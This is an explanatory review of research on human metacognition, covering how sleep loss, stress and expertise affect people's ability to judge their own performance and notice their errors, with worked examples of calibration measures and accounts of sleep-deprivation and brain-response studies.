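# How fatigue, stress and a sense of expertise affect experts' awareness of their own errors

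## What it means to monitor one's own judgement

Self-monitoring means judging how well one is performing and whether a given answer is right. Psychologists call it metacognition, and it became a subject of its own in the 1970s, partly through research on children. *The future of metacognition research* (Katyal and Fleming, 2024) describes a classroom observation that the psychologist John Flavell published in 1979. Older pupils who studied for a while and then said they were ready for the test were usually right, but younger pupils who said they were ready were usually wrong.

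Adults monitor their own judgement better than small children do, though far from perfectly, and in some jobs this ability matters a great deal. A doctor or pilot who can tell which of her judgements are shaky can check them, ask a colleague or stop work. Otherwise, she will act on them as readily as on her good ones. The same is true of someone whose job is to check an AI system's work. Fatigue, stress and a sense of expertise could each weaken this ability, but whether they appear to do so depends a good deal on what researchers measure.

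### Three questions about one's own performance

A person can ask how well she is doing overall, whether a particular answer is right, and whether she has just made a mistake. People seem to use different information to answer each question.

Researchers study the overall judgement by asking for a single rating after a whole test. Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements* that such ratings draw more on people's beliefs about themselves than answer-by-answer ratings do, and tend to be more overconfident. Someone who believes she thinks badly without sleep can rate herself low without having noticed anything go wrong. Confidence in a single answer depends more on how quickly and easily the answer came. Effort is an imperfect guide to accuracy, because a task can feel harder without the answers getting worse.

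Noticing a mistake is different again, and often takes only a fraction of a second, as when a typist feels her finger hit the wrong key. *The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring* (Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues, 2021) divides the handling of errors into the brain's unconscious detection, conscious awareness, and the adjustment afterwards, when the person corrects the response or takes more care on the next one. From here on, "error awareness" means the conscious part.

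People can judge how often they are wrong without being able to tell which of their judgements are wrong. A radiologist at the end of a night shift, for example, may correctly estimate that about one in twenty of her readings is wrong but have no idea which ones.

### A hundred answers, rested and tired

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a person says "80% sure" on many occasions and is right on 80% of them, she is well calibrated at that level. Sensitivity is how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. A person can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. The terms vary between papers, and some psychologists use "calibration" for something close to sensitivity.

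Suppose a person answers 100 questions when rested and another 100 after a bad night's sleep, and estimates how likely each answer is to be right.

| State | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Rested | 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Tired | 75% | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| Tired | 55% | 50 | 32 | 18 |

When rested, an expert gets 75 of 100 judgements right, and her average confidence is 75%. When tired, she gets 65 right, and her average confidence is 65%. By these overall figures, her self-knowledge is perfect both times, and she knows exactly how much worse she does when tired.

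Suppose a colleague has time to recheck half of her answers and picks the half she felt less sure about. On the rested day, the colleague finds 20 of the 25 errors. On the tired day, she knows how often she is wrong but can hardly tell which answers are wrong, so the colleague finds 18 of the 35 errors, about as many as a random half would contain.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, puts a figure on this. For each answer, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result; the average over all answers is the score, and lower is better. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set out how it splits into three parts:

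Brier score = O + C − R

The outcome term O depends only on accuracy: it is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones. C measures miscalibration. At each confidence level, take the gap between the stated confidence and the share right, square it, and average the squares, weighting each level by its number of answers. R is resolution, and it captures sensitivity. Here the gap is between the share right at that level and the share right overall, again squared and averaged in the same way. Half of the answers fall at each level, so:

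Rested: R = ½(0.90 − 0.75)² + ½(0.60 − 0.75)² = 0.0225

Tired: R = ½(0.66 − 0.65)² + ½(0.64 − 0.65)² = 0.0001

She has lost nearly all of her resolution, and her calibration has worsened too. On the tired day she was nine points overconfident about the answers she felt surer of and nine points underconfident about the others. These errors raise C from 0 to 0.0081, but they cancel out in the averages, which still match. Her full score rises from 0.165 to 0.2355. If she had said "65%" for every question on the tired day, she would have scored 0.2275, so her attempts to tell good answers from bad made her score slightly worse.

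### Allowing for how well the person does the task

In the example, her accuracy fell as well, and sensitivity tends to fall with accuracy for reasons unrelated to self-monitoring. Someone who guesses every answer on a two-choice test will get about half of them right, but however well she knows herself, she can't tell which ones. So when tired people do worse at a task, some loss of sensitivity is expected, and the question is whether they lose more than the drop in accuracy would explain.

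Metacognitive efficiency is metacognitive sensitivity, or how well a person's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones, adjusted for how well she does the task. The usual calculation starts from d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone tells two things apart, such as scans with and without a tumour, regardless of any bias towards one answer. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau used people's confidence ratings to calculate a second figure, meta-d′, which is the d′ an ideal self-monitor would need to match the person's sensitivity. Efficiency is meta-d′ divided by the person's actual d′. A value of 1 is the theoretical ideal, and Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 as meaning that 30% of the evidence behind the decision was lost when the person judged her confidence.

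Katyal and Fleming describe this ratio as the field's gold standard but also list its faults. For example, it comes out too high when a test mixes easy and hard questions, because people can lower their confidence on visibly hard questions without any insight into their own thinking.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, ran the same tests on 17 such measures using existing data. All 17 fell when a few per cent of the confidence ratings were deliberately corrupted, so all of them pick up something real, but none was free of faults. The simpler measures, including meta-d′ before the division, rose steeply when the task got easier. The ratio largely removed that dependence, though it overcorrected slightly, but its results were hard to repeat. Among 70 people tested on six days, efficiency scores from different days agreed at 0.42 on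 a scale where 1 is perfect, even with 400 answers behind each score, and at 0.16 with 50 answers. Average confidence agreed at above 0.86.

People's general level of confidence is stable, but their measured efficiency varies from day to day. This variation is a bigger problem for ranking individuals than for experiments that compare the same people rested and tired. If a hospital used a 50-question test to identify its best self-monitors, the results would mostly reflect chance.

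### How a change in confidence can pass for a change in self-monitoring

Some people give higher confidence ratings than others overall, and the same person may give lower ratings on a bad day. Suppose the rested person in the example keeps her accuracy but takes 15 points off every confidence rating, saying 75% where she used to say 90% and 45% where she used to say 60%. She is now underconfident, but she can still tell her right answers from her wrong ones as well as before, and her resolution is still 0.0225.

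But suppose the experimenter had given her only two buttons, "sure" and "unsure", and she pressed "sure" only when her confidence was above 80%. Before the change, her "sure" answers would have been right far more often than her "unsure" ones. Afterwards she would never press "sure", so she would appear to have lost all insight. The same problem, in milder form, affects the simple correlations between confidence and accuracy that many studies report. Rahnev found that even the efficiency ratio tends to be somewhat higher when people use higher ratings, so a general drop in confidence could look like a small loss of efficiency.

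A person's self-monitoring can also appear to improve when it hasn't. Someone who is normally ten points overconfident might lower all her confidence ratings after a sleepless night because it is common knowledge that tired people make mistakes. Her ratings would probably become more accurate, even though she had observed nothing about her own performance. Boardman and colleagues raise this possibility for the sleep studies they reviewed, in which people often gave more cautious estimates after losing sleep. None of those studies controlled for general confidence or task performance.

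A single overall rating is especially hard to interpret. Sundelin and colleagues describe a person who gets 80% of a test right and rates her performance 7 out of 9. She may have judged her score correctly and think 80% deserves a 7, or she may believe she got 95% right but think the test was so easy that even 95% deserves only a 7. A tired person may also mean that she did well considering how badly she slept. The researchers therefore asked only whether people could tell if they had performed above or below the median, which provides less detail but requires fewer assumptions.

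### Three ways to be overconfident

Overconfidence is confidence higher than accuracy warrants, but researchers have used the word for three different things. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate them with the example of a ten-question quiz. A student who thinks he got five right when he got three shows overestimation. A student who thinks her score was the best in the class, when half the class beat her, shows overplacement, or overrating oneself against others. The third form, overprecision, is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. People asked for ranges that are 90% certain to contain figures such as the length of the Nile give ranges so narrow that they contain the true figure less than half the time.

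On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores yet believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, both tendencies reverse. Moore and Healy attribute this to what people know. After a test, a person has imperfect information about her own score and worse information about everyone else's, so she relies on her earlier expectations, especially when judging others. Suppose she expected scores of five out of ten, but the quiz was very hard and everyone, including her, got two. She might guess three for herself and four for the others. She would then have overestimated her own score and underrated herself relative to the group, and neither error would have come from vanity.

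This reasoning complicates research on fatigue. If a bad night's sleep lowers a person's score and she is only dimly aware of the drop, her estimate will fall by less than her score unless she also expects less of herself. She will then overestimate herself more than she does when rested, even though her information about her own performance is no worse.

A similar problem affects the well-known finding by Justin Kruger and David Dunning that the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most. Kruger and Dunning took this to mean that incompetence leaves people unable to recognise it in themselves. Fleming and Lau object that the experiments relied on one overall rating per person, which cannot distinguish a habit of rating oneself highly from an inability to notice one's errors.

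Asking people how confident they are in each answer fixes that problem, but when a question has two options, this method can't separate overestimating one's performance from being too certain of a belief. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur and not a precious stone is doing both. By Moore and Healy's count, about three quarters of the studies of overestimation used this kind of question.

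### What the brain does after a mistake

Electrodes on the scalp pick up two responses in the half second after a person presses a wrong key. The error-related negativity, or ERN, is a dip in voltage over the front and middle of the head that peaks within about a tenth of a second. Researchers link it to detecting the error, which can happen without awareness. The error positivity, or Pe, is a rise in voltage further back on the head, roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the key press. It is associated with becoming aware of the error.

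The evidence linking the Pe to error awareness is stronger than the evidence for the ERN. In *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, Kirschner, Humann and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier experiments and found that the Pe was tied to errors people noticed, whereas results were mixed on whether the ERN differs between noticed and unnoticed errors. *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, a 2021 review, describes an experiment in which the Pe grew steadily as people became more certain that they had erred. This suggests that confidence in an answer and awareness of an error come from much the same process.

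Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) separated two brain responses to errors, the error-related negativity (ERN) and the error positivity (Pe), in an experiment reported in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*. Participants pressed a key for the middle letter in a row and ignored the letters on either side, knowing that a response to the side letters was always wrong. On a third of the trials the middle letter never appeared, so participants could not know the right answer, but they could still know they had made an error if they had responded to the side letters. Of 33 participants, 21 were good at catching these errors and reported about 82% of them. Their recordings showed a clear Pe and, in the main comparison, no ERN. That comparison had to take its correct responses from trials where the middle letter was visible, and choosing different trials produced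 a small difference, so the absence of an ERN is slightly less certain than the title suggests. Still, a weaker ERN in a tired person does not establish that they notice fewer of their errors.

A weaker Pe is stronger evidence that people are noticing fewer of their errors, but it is not conclusive. Researchers average the recordings over many errors, and Boardman and colleagues note that this average can shrink either because people notice fewer errors or because the timing of their noticing varies more, which flattens the peak. Asking people after each response whether it was wrong is a more direct test. Some experiments instead have people press a button only when they notice an error, but Kirschner and colleagues warn that this discourages people from reporting errors they are unsure about. People who must report their errors may also watch for them more closely than they would at work.

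### Stress and sleep loss in the laboratory

Acute stress is the short-lived bodily and mental response to a threat or demand. Adrenaline rises within seconds. Through a slower chain of signals, the brain prompts the adrenal glands to release the hormone cortisol, which usually peaks in saliva 20 to 30 minutes after the stress begins. Experimenters commonly induce acute stress by having volunteers give a speech and do mental arithmetic before a stern panel, or hold a hand in ice water. Because cortisol rises slowly, volunteers tested five minutes after the speech are in a different bodily state from those tested half an hour after it. Cortisol is also high in the morning and low at night, so the time of day of testing matters too.

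Total sleep deprivation means going without any sleep for one or more nights. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* (2022) explains that laboratories use it more often than sleep restriction because it produces large deficits quickly. Of the 28 studies that Boardman and colleagues gathered, 20 used it. Sleep restriction means sleeping too little on one or more nights, for example four hours a night. Boardman and colleagues set the threshold at under six hours, while *Novel Measures to Assess the Effects of Partial Sleep Deprivation* gives under seven as the common definition. Sleep restriction is studied less, although outside the laboratory short nights are frequent and people seldom go a whole night without sleep.

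## Two weeks of short nights: do tired people know they are impaired?

The best-known experiment on sleep restriction, reported in *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues, 2003), gave some volunteers only four or six hours in bed each night for two weeks. Their attention kept getting worse, but their ratings of their own sleepiness rose only slightly after the first few days. The researchers concluded that the volunteers were "largely unaware" of their decline. However, they inferred this from the sleepiness ratings, and studies that asked people how well they had performed gave more mixed results.

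### What happened over 14 nights

The volunteers were 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. After three days with eight hours in bed each night, 35 of them followed one of three randomly assigned sleep schedules for 14 nights. All 35 got up at 7:30, but nine went to bed at 23:30, thirteen at 1:30 and thirteen at 3:30. The other 13 volunteers went three nights without sleep in a separate experiment, so comparisons with them are only rough. Staff monitored everyone continuously and allowed no naps.

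The volunteers took a set of tests every two hours while they were awake. The most important was the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person watches for signals for ten minutes and presses a button as soon as each one appears. A response that takes half a second or more counts as a lapse of attention.

Lapses hardly changed in the eight-hour group. They increased day after day in the six-hour group, and faster in the four-hour group. On the seventh day, the six-hour group averaged 54 lapses over nine tests and the four-hour group averaged 70 (Banks and Dinges, 2007, *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction*). Across all the groups, lapses rose almost in a straight line with the total time a person had been awake beyond about 16 hours a day.

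Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, a 2026 summary by a scheduling company, reports that after two weeks, the experiment's six-hour group did about as badly on the vigilance task as people do after one night without sleep. Only the four-hour group did as badly as people do after two. People often overstate the result by quoting the experiment as showing that two weeks of six-hour nights are as bad as two sleepless nights.

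The volunteers also rated how sleepy they felt. Their ratings rose when the short nights began, but only a little after that, while their lapses kept increasing. The four-hour group lapsed more than the six-hour group, but its sleepiness ratings were not reliably higher. On the seven-point Stanford Sleepiness Scale, ratings rose by more than two points after three days without sleep and by about one point after two weeks of short nights.

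Van Dongen and colleagues reasoned that if people had felt their decline, their sleepiness ratings would have kept rising as their performance worsened. They suggested that this lack of awareness may explain why people often assume that short nights do no harm.

The comparison between the four-hour and six-hour groups is weak evidence for this. With 13 people in each group, even the difference in lapses only narrowly passed the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.036), so the study could easily have missed a real difference in sleepiness. The comparison over time is stronger evidence because it follows the same people for two weeks.

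The size of the mismatch also depends on whether performance really keeps falling. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (Belenky and colleagues, 2003) reports a similar experiment in which 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours a day in bed for a week. The three-hour group got steadily worse, but Soon notes that response speed in the five-hour and seven-hour groups fell and then seemed to level off. If moderately short nights lower performance to a stable level, people whose sleepiness also levels off are less mistaken than the 14-night experiment suggests.

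### Why feeling sleepy differs from judging one's performance

The main objection to this conclusion is that rating your sleepiness is different from estimating your performance. A person can feel only moderately sleepy and still know that she missed a dozen signals in the last ten minutes, or feel exhausted and believe, rightly or wrongly, that she did fine. Boardman and colleagues left sleepiness studies out of their 2021 review for this reason.

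The volunteers may even have been right about how sleepy they were. *Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) describes brain recordings from some of the same volunteers, made while they were awake and staring at a dot. Certain slow brain waves normally strengthen as people get sleepier, but over the two weeks these waves did not strengthen more in the groups that slept less. The recordings covered only six people per group, but they suggest that a person who reports feeling only a little sleepier may be describing her state correctly even while her attention is failing.

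Practice may also have hidden some of the decline. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, show that on an addition and subtraction test repeated throughout the experiment, the eight-hour group improved steadily with practice, while the four-hour group hardly improved. A volunteer in the four-hour group who compared her scores from one day to the next would have seen no drop. She was doing worse than she would have with enough sleep, but she would have needed to see the rested group's scores to know that. Much the same could happen to someone who starts a new job while sleeping badly.

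Feelings of alertness do carry some information about performance. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness* (Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues, 2016) analysed data from 17 people who lived for weeks without clocks or daylight, on "days" lasting almost 43 hours. This schedule let the researchers separate the effect of being awake for a long time from that of the body's internal clock. They tried to predict each test score from how alert the person felt, the state of the internal clock, the hours since waking and the accumulated sleep loss.

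How alert people felt was the best single predictor of performance on all three tests, but it was a weak one, and adding the other three improved predictions of vigilance. In the nine people who were short of sleep, the average reaction time rose from 369 milliseconds in the first week to 1,511 in the third, and the average alertness rating fell from 81 to 53 on a 100-point scale, so they clearly noticed some change. The other eight had enough time for sleep overall, but their average reaction time still rose from 322 to 593 milliseconds, while their average alertness rating barely changed, from 65 to 63. Reaction times varied enormously in both groups, so the averages are rough.

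### What people say when asked about their performance

A more direct method is to ask people how well they did and compare their answers with their scores. Boardman, Bei and colleagues did this with 40 adults in *The ability to self-monitor cognitive performance during 60 h total sleep deprivation* (2018). They tested the volunteers when rested, at intervals over 60 hours awake, and after two nights of recovery sleep. The volunteers did the vigilance task and an arithmetic task with three levels of difficulty, and reported how fast or accurate they thought they had been.

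Their performance on both tasks fell during the sleepless period. They judged their decline on the vigilance task accurately, but on arithmetic they thought they were doing worse than they were, increasingly so as the problems got harder. The researchers counted these wrong estimates as a failure of self-monitoring, but the error was the opposite of the one Van Dongen and colleagues had inferred.

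The vigilance task may be easier to judge. Bermudez and colleagues used a version that displays the reaction time at every response, while their addition test gave no feedback. If the two tasks in the 60-hour experiment differed in the same way, people could have read their vigilance scores off the screen but had to guess how well they had done at arithmetic. In many real tasks, such as reading scans or reviewing contracts, people also rarely learn straight away whether they were right.

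Earlier experiments also gave different results for different tasks. In studies by Baranski and colleagues, summarised in a review by Boardman and colleagues, people overestimated their general knowledge about equally whether rested or sleep-deprived. They judged their performance on perceptual comparisons, such as deciding which of two things is larger, accurately until they had been awake for 54 hours, and then overestimated it. In another of these studies, sleep loss made people too pessimistic about their logical reasoning and too optimistic about their vigilance. The vigilance result conflicts with the accurate estimates in the 60-hour experiment.

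Blagrove and Akehurst likewise found that sleep-deprived people underestimated themselves more on a test of logical reasoning, but their estimates became more accurate on a test of abstract reasoning.

### Confidence in single answers

Only six of the studies in the 2021 review compared people's confidence in their answers with their accuracy. In two of them, Baranski and colleagues plotted the share of right answers at each level of confidence and found that going without sleep did not change the relationship. With or without sleep, people were overconfident about general knowledge and well calibrated on perceptual comparisons and mental addition.

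Other studies did find a change. Aidman, Jackson and Kleitman (2018), in *Effects of sleep deprivation on executive functioning, cognitive abilities, metacognitive confidence*, kept 13 male Australian soldiers awake for 40 hours. Each morning and night for two days, the soldiers took tests of attention, memory and reasoning, and one in which they made medical diagnoses and rated their confidence in them. Their cognitive performance fell after the sleepless night, but their self-monitoring fell significantly more. The researchers suggested that tired people may make poor decisions more because they stop noticing when their thinking is unreliable than because they think less well.

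The evidence for this is thin, because the sample was only thirteen people, and they were young soldiers making diagnoses in a test, not doctors with patients. Boardman and colleagues add that the link between confidence and accuracy weakened in only some of the test sessions, with no obvious pattern, both in this experiment and in Blagrove and Akehurst's. If fatigue steadily reduced people's insight, one would expect the link to keep weakening the longer they stayed awake.

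Two further studies, by Harrison and Horne and by Matthew and colleagues, found that people who were short of sleep gave more wrong answers with high confidence. This is worrying because nobody is likely to recheck an answer its author feels sure of. But tired people give more wrong answers of every kind, so confident errors should increase somewhat even if people's sensitivity to their own errors stays the same.

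The reviewers concluded that a sleep-deprived person's more confident answers are still more likely to be right than her less confident ones, but warned that her confident answers are not necessarily good. They recommended that future studies collect a confidence rating for every answer and analyse the ratings with meta-d′.

### Fourteen tasks on which estimates changed

Eleven studies in the review tested whether sleep loss changes how accurately people estimate their performance. Seven found a change on at least one task, and several of these also found no change on other tasks. The reviewers counted 14 tasks on which estimates changed:

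| Change after sleep loss | Tasks |
|---|---|
| People underestimated themselves more | 6 |
| People overestimated themselves more | 5 |
| People's estimates became more accurate | 3 |

People overestimated themselves more after sleep loss on only five of the 14 tasks. On the other nine, their estimates became more cautious or more accurate. If sleep loss simply made people unaware of their decline, they should usually have overestimated themselves more. The tasks varied widely. In one study by Daviaux and colleagues, for example, people who had not slept underestimated how high a step they could manage. In another, by Terlizzese and colleagues, women on short sleep underestimated themselves compared with rested women, but men did not.

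The count leaves out every task on which sleep loss made no difference, and it gives a small study as much weight as a large one. Six against five is also far too close to show that tired people tend to be pessimistic.

The reviewers also pooled seven studies and found that people underestimated their own performance whether or not they had slept. The underestimation was somewhat smaller after sleep loss, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. A simple explanation would be that people's scores dropped more than their estimates did, which would bring the two closer together without any gain in insight. The pooled result also leaves out every study in which sleep loss led to overestimation, because none of them reported enough data to be included.

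In four other studies, people slept for two to four hours on a single night and rated their own performance, and researchers checked whether the ratings correlated with the scores. In all four, average ratings moved in the expected direction after the short night, but the correlations varied widely. Philip and colleagues found a correlation in rested people in the laboratory but none when people drove on real roads, whether they were rested or tired. Smith and colleagues found the largest gaps between ratings and scores in people who were short of sleep, but the worst performers assessed themselves most accurately.

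The correlation between people's scores and their ratings of their own performance is a poor test of awareness. Suppose everyone in a group scores ten points worse and lowers their rating by exactly the right amount. The whole group has noticed its decline, but the correlation doesn't change. Boardman and colleagues criticise researchers who treated a significant correlation as proof of insight and the lack of one as proof that people were unaware. They also found studies in which researchers reported a correlation in rested people but not in tired people, and attributed this to sleep loss without testing whether the two correlations differed. With few participants, two such results can easily arise by chance.

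### A larger test after one night without sleep

Sundelin and colleagues avoided the problem of small samples by recruiting 182 healthy people aged 18 to 45. They asked everyone to spend eight to nine hours in bed for three nights, then assigned half to stay awake in the laboratory on the fourth night while the other half slept at home. The next day everyone took five short tests on a smartphone, once in the morning, once after lunch and once in the late afternoon. After each test they rated how well they had done, from 1 (very poorly) to 9 (very well).

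People who had not slept generally scored lower than rested people, and as a group they were right to rate themselves lower. Among rested people, 68% of ratings were at or above the median for everyone in the experiment, compared with 51% among those who had not slept.

The researchers then checked whether each person had placed herself on the correct side of the median. Tired people were right 55% of the time and rested people 59%, so neither group did much better than the roughly 50% expected by chance. The researchers estimated a probability below 1% that the true difference between the groups was more than ten percentage points, and a 21% probability that it was more than five, so a modest loss of insight remains possible.

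The two groups were nearly equal, but this is hard to interpret because even rested people could barely judge where they stood. As the researchers acknowledge, fatigue cannot much reduce insight in people who have little to begin with. The results for the five tests suggest that this may have hidden an effect of fatigue. The ranges in the table below are 90% credible intervals, each with a 90% probability of containing the true figure under the researchers' model.

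| Test | Rated themselves at or above the median: rested | No sleep | Placed themselves correctly: rested | No sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 68% | 56% | 51–62% | 52–63% |
| Recognising words from a list | 76% | 50% | 63–73% | 57–67% |
| Remembering the order of squares | 63% | 45% | 62–73% | 54–64% |
| Naming the colour of printed words | 65% | 50% | 46–57% | 45–56% |
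| Reacting to a letter | 69% | 54% | 44–55% | 41–52% |

Rested people placed themselves clearly better than chance only on the two memory tests. On those same tests, tired people seem to have placed themselves noticeably less accurately than rested people. On the other three, the two groups were almost equally accurate. We would expect this pattern if sleep loss reduces insight on tests where rested people have some. But it rests on two tests out of five, the researchers had planned to combine all five, and the data on the word test are also compatible with no difference between the groups.

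The measure can also misjudge people who know they have got worse. If a very good performer drops to just above average after a sleepless night and therefore gives herself a low rating, she is counted as wrong because she still beat the median. People also had to judge themselves on unfamiliar tests without seeing anyone else's results, whereas a nurse or driver who has done the same job for years, both rested and tired, has a much better basis for comparison.

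A second experiment in the same project should help with some of these problems. *Too tired to know?*, the grant description from Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, gives its size as 300 people. The project's methods also include limiting sleep to four hours a night and measuring confidence.

### Insight or expectation

Tired people usually rate their own performance lower, but this may only be because they expect to do worse after a bad night. If so, their ratings should fall by a similar amount on every task, whether or not they did worse on it. If they are noticing real changes, their ratings should fall most on the tasks where their performance has fallen most.

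Some of the evidence suggests that tired people rate their performance lower because they expect to do worse. In an earlier analysis of the data from the 182 people, going without sleep impaired performance on every test except colour naming. Yet their ratings fell by 15 percentage points on both that test and the reaction test, as the table above shows. Sundelin and colleagues also cite a study by Nishimura and colleagues in which nurses on a night shift were more pessimistic about a simple reaction test, although their performance was hardly worse. This held after the researchers accounted for how long the nurses had slept and been awake.

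After two nights of recovery sleep, the volunteers in the 60-hour experiment overestimated how much their performance on the vigilance task had improved. People who believe that sleep restores them would make this mistake, and it could lead someone to return to demanding work too early.

Effort is a third possible explanation. Tasks feel harder after a sleepless night, so a person who has worked harder to stay accurate may rate her performance too low. This could explain why the volunteers in the 60-hour experiment were most pessimistic about the hardest arithmetic.

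There is also some evidence that tired people have real insight into their impairment. The accurate estimates on the vigilance task in that experiment are hard to explain by expectation alone, although feedback may have helped. Sundelin and colleagues also cite research in which drivers' awareness of being sleepy and driving badly predicted how impaired their driving was. Drivers get constant feedback from the road and have years of experience to compare it with.

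Expectation is also less useful to some people than to others. *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss* (Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues, 2004) found that people differ in how badly sleep loss affects them, and that these differences are stable, like a trait. Someone who assumes she is affected as much as the average person will be too cautious if she copes better than average and not cautious enough if she copes worse. People do not seem to know reliably how well they cope. Earlier work that Sundelin and colleagues cite found that people's judgements were poor predictors of their own impairment.

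Still, a general expectation of doing badly can be enough for some decisions. A surgeon who assumes she is worse after a night without sleep can postpone an operation, even if she has never noticed a slip. The same assumption will not help her find the error in notes she has already written. In one study in the 2021 review, Lust asked people about each response separately. Those on short sleep recognised their correct responses as well as rested people did, but they were more likely to mistake an error for a correct response.

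## Noticing one's own errors after too little sleep

Lust asked people to judge their responses one at a time, which is closer to what a professional needs than a rating for a whole test. In *Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss* (Boardman, Cross and colleagues, 2024), tired people signalled each mistake as they noticed it, while electrodes recorded their brain responses. People noticed fewer of their errors and took longer to notice them after several short nights, but not after going without sleep altogether, which is the reverse of what one would expect.

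### How the Error Awareness Task works

The Error Awareness Task produces mistakes that people sometimes notice and sometimes miss. Names of colours appear on a screen one after another, and participants press a button for each one unless it repeats the previous word or its letters are in the wrong colour, such as "green" in yellow. In the version used in *Sleep Deprivation in Young and Healthy Subjects Is More Sensitively Identified by Higher Frequencies of Electrodermal Activity*, each word stays on screen for 900 milliseconds and the next follows 600 milliseconds later. Pressing soon becomes a habit, so participants sometimes press when they should not.

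If she notices, she presses a second button. The experimenters can then work out what share of her errors she noticed and how quickly.

Steinhauser and Yeung (2012), in *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*, treat noticing an error as a decision. Evidence of an error builds up after a person responds, and she becomes aware of the error when there is enough of it. They argue that the Pe, the later of the two brain responses to an error, reflects how much evidence has built up. On this account, a tired person could report fewer errors because the evidence is weaker or builds more slowly, or because she requires more of it before reporting an error.

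In the 2024 experiments, 27 people did the task on restricted sleep, which Sundelin and colleagues describe as three short nights. They signalled a smaller share of their errors, took longer to do so, and had a smaller Pe. The smaller Pe suggests that the evidence of an error was weaker or came later, and that these people were not just more reluctant to press the button. Another 14 people did the task after total sleep deprivation, which did not detectably change the share of errors they noticed, their ERN or their Pe.

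### Why a sleepless night appeared to do no harm

Chance is the simplest explanation for the different results. Even when researchers compare each person with herself, a study of 14 people has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the average change is large, about 0.8 times the standard deviation (a measure of how much the change varies from person to person). A study of 27 people has the same chance of detecting an average change of about 0.56 standard deviations. The smaller experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A significant result in only one of the experiments also doesn't establish that short nights do more harm than no sleep.

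Earlier experiments did find effects of a sleepless night. In their 2021 review, Boardman and colleagues report that the ERN was smaller after sleep loss in six of ten studies and the Pe in five of nine, though one study found a larger Pe on one of its tasks. When they pooled the seven studies with usable data, both responses were clearly smaller after sleep loss, and the Pe results were especially consistent across studies. All seven studies kept people awake for 20 to 34 hours. The studies were small, with 8 to 49 participants each, but together they make it likely that a sleepless night weakens the brain's response to errors.

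Whether people have to signal their errors may also matter. The reviewers noted in 2021 that none of these studies had used button presses or similar reports to check whether people consciously noticed each error. Having to signal errors can make people more watchful, which might explain why the 14 sleepless people did so well. But the 27 people on short sleep also had to signal their errors, and they still missed more.

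Perhaps the instruction helps most when people know they are in a bad state. Someone who feels exhausted after a sleepless night may make a special effort for the length of a test. After three short nights, the same person may feel nearly normal and make no such effort. This conjecture fits the two-week experiment described earlier, in which sleepiness ratings rose much less after two weeks of short nights than after three days without sleep.

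Few other studies have examined short nights. In a study covered by the 2021 review, Gossard and colleagues limited 18 people to four hours' sleep for nine nights and found a smaller ERN and a smaller, later Pe. Lust's study of 42 people, some of whom also slept for four hours, found no change in either response, although those on short sleep were more likely to mistake an error for a correct answer. These two studies and the 2024 experiment all found that short sleep affects how people handle errors, but their findings on what happens in the brain differ.

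Even if people really do notice the same share of their errors after a sleepless night, they can still miss more errors if they make more. For example, someone who notices 80% of her errors misses eight if she makes 40 when rested, and twelve if she makes 60 when tired.

### What a smaller Pe can mean

The average Pe can shrink a lot just because the time people take to notice an error varies more from one error to the next.

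A researcher who looks only at the height of the peak in an averaged recording can get the same figure for someone who noticed every error as for someone who missed half. Suppose a person makes ten errors, and each one she notices produces a bump in the recording 10 microvolts high and a tenth of a second wide, while those she misses produce none. If she notices all ten and every bump comes at the same moment after the wrong key press, the average is also 10 microvolts high. If five of the bumps come a fifth of a second later than the rest, the average has two bumps of 5 microvolts each. If she notices only five errors, all at the same moment after the key press, the average has one bump of 5 microvolts.

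Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013), in *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?*, warn that such differences in timing can produce false differences between groups. In one experiment they describe, the size and timing of the Pe followed the moment when people signalled an error more closely than the moment when they made it. They therefore recommend aligning the recordings to the signal. In the 2024 experiment, people on short sleep took longer to signal their errors, so timing could account for some of the drop in their Pe. The evidence that they missed more errors comes from the button presses and doesn't depend on the Pe.

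A smaller Pe might also mean that people notice their errors but care less about them. Klein and colleagues list this among the competing theories of what the Pe reflects. Murphy and colleagues raise the possibility in the title of their paper, which includes the question "I know what I am doing, but do I care?" Their experiment, covered in the 2021 review, fits this explanation fairly well. They tested 17 women after about 20 hours awake and found an unchanged ERN, a smaller Pe and less of the usual slowing after errors.

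The Pe may also shrink because sleep loss weakens many of the brain's slower responses. In *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, Chmiel and Nadobnik (2026) reviewed 82 studies of sleep-deprived people and found that responses in the middle and later stages of processing typically became smaller and slower across many kinds of tasks, including those unrelated to errors. These changes sometimes appeared when people were performing only slightly worse. Among the responses to errors, the ERN was often smaller, while results for the Pe varied more.

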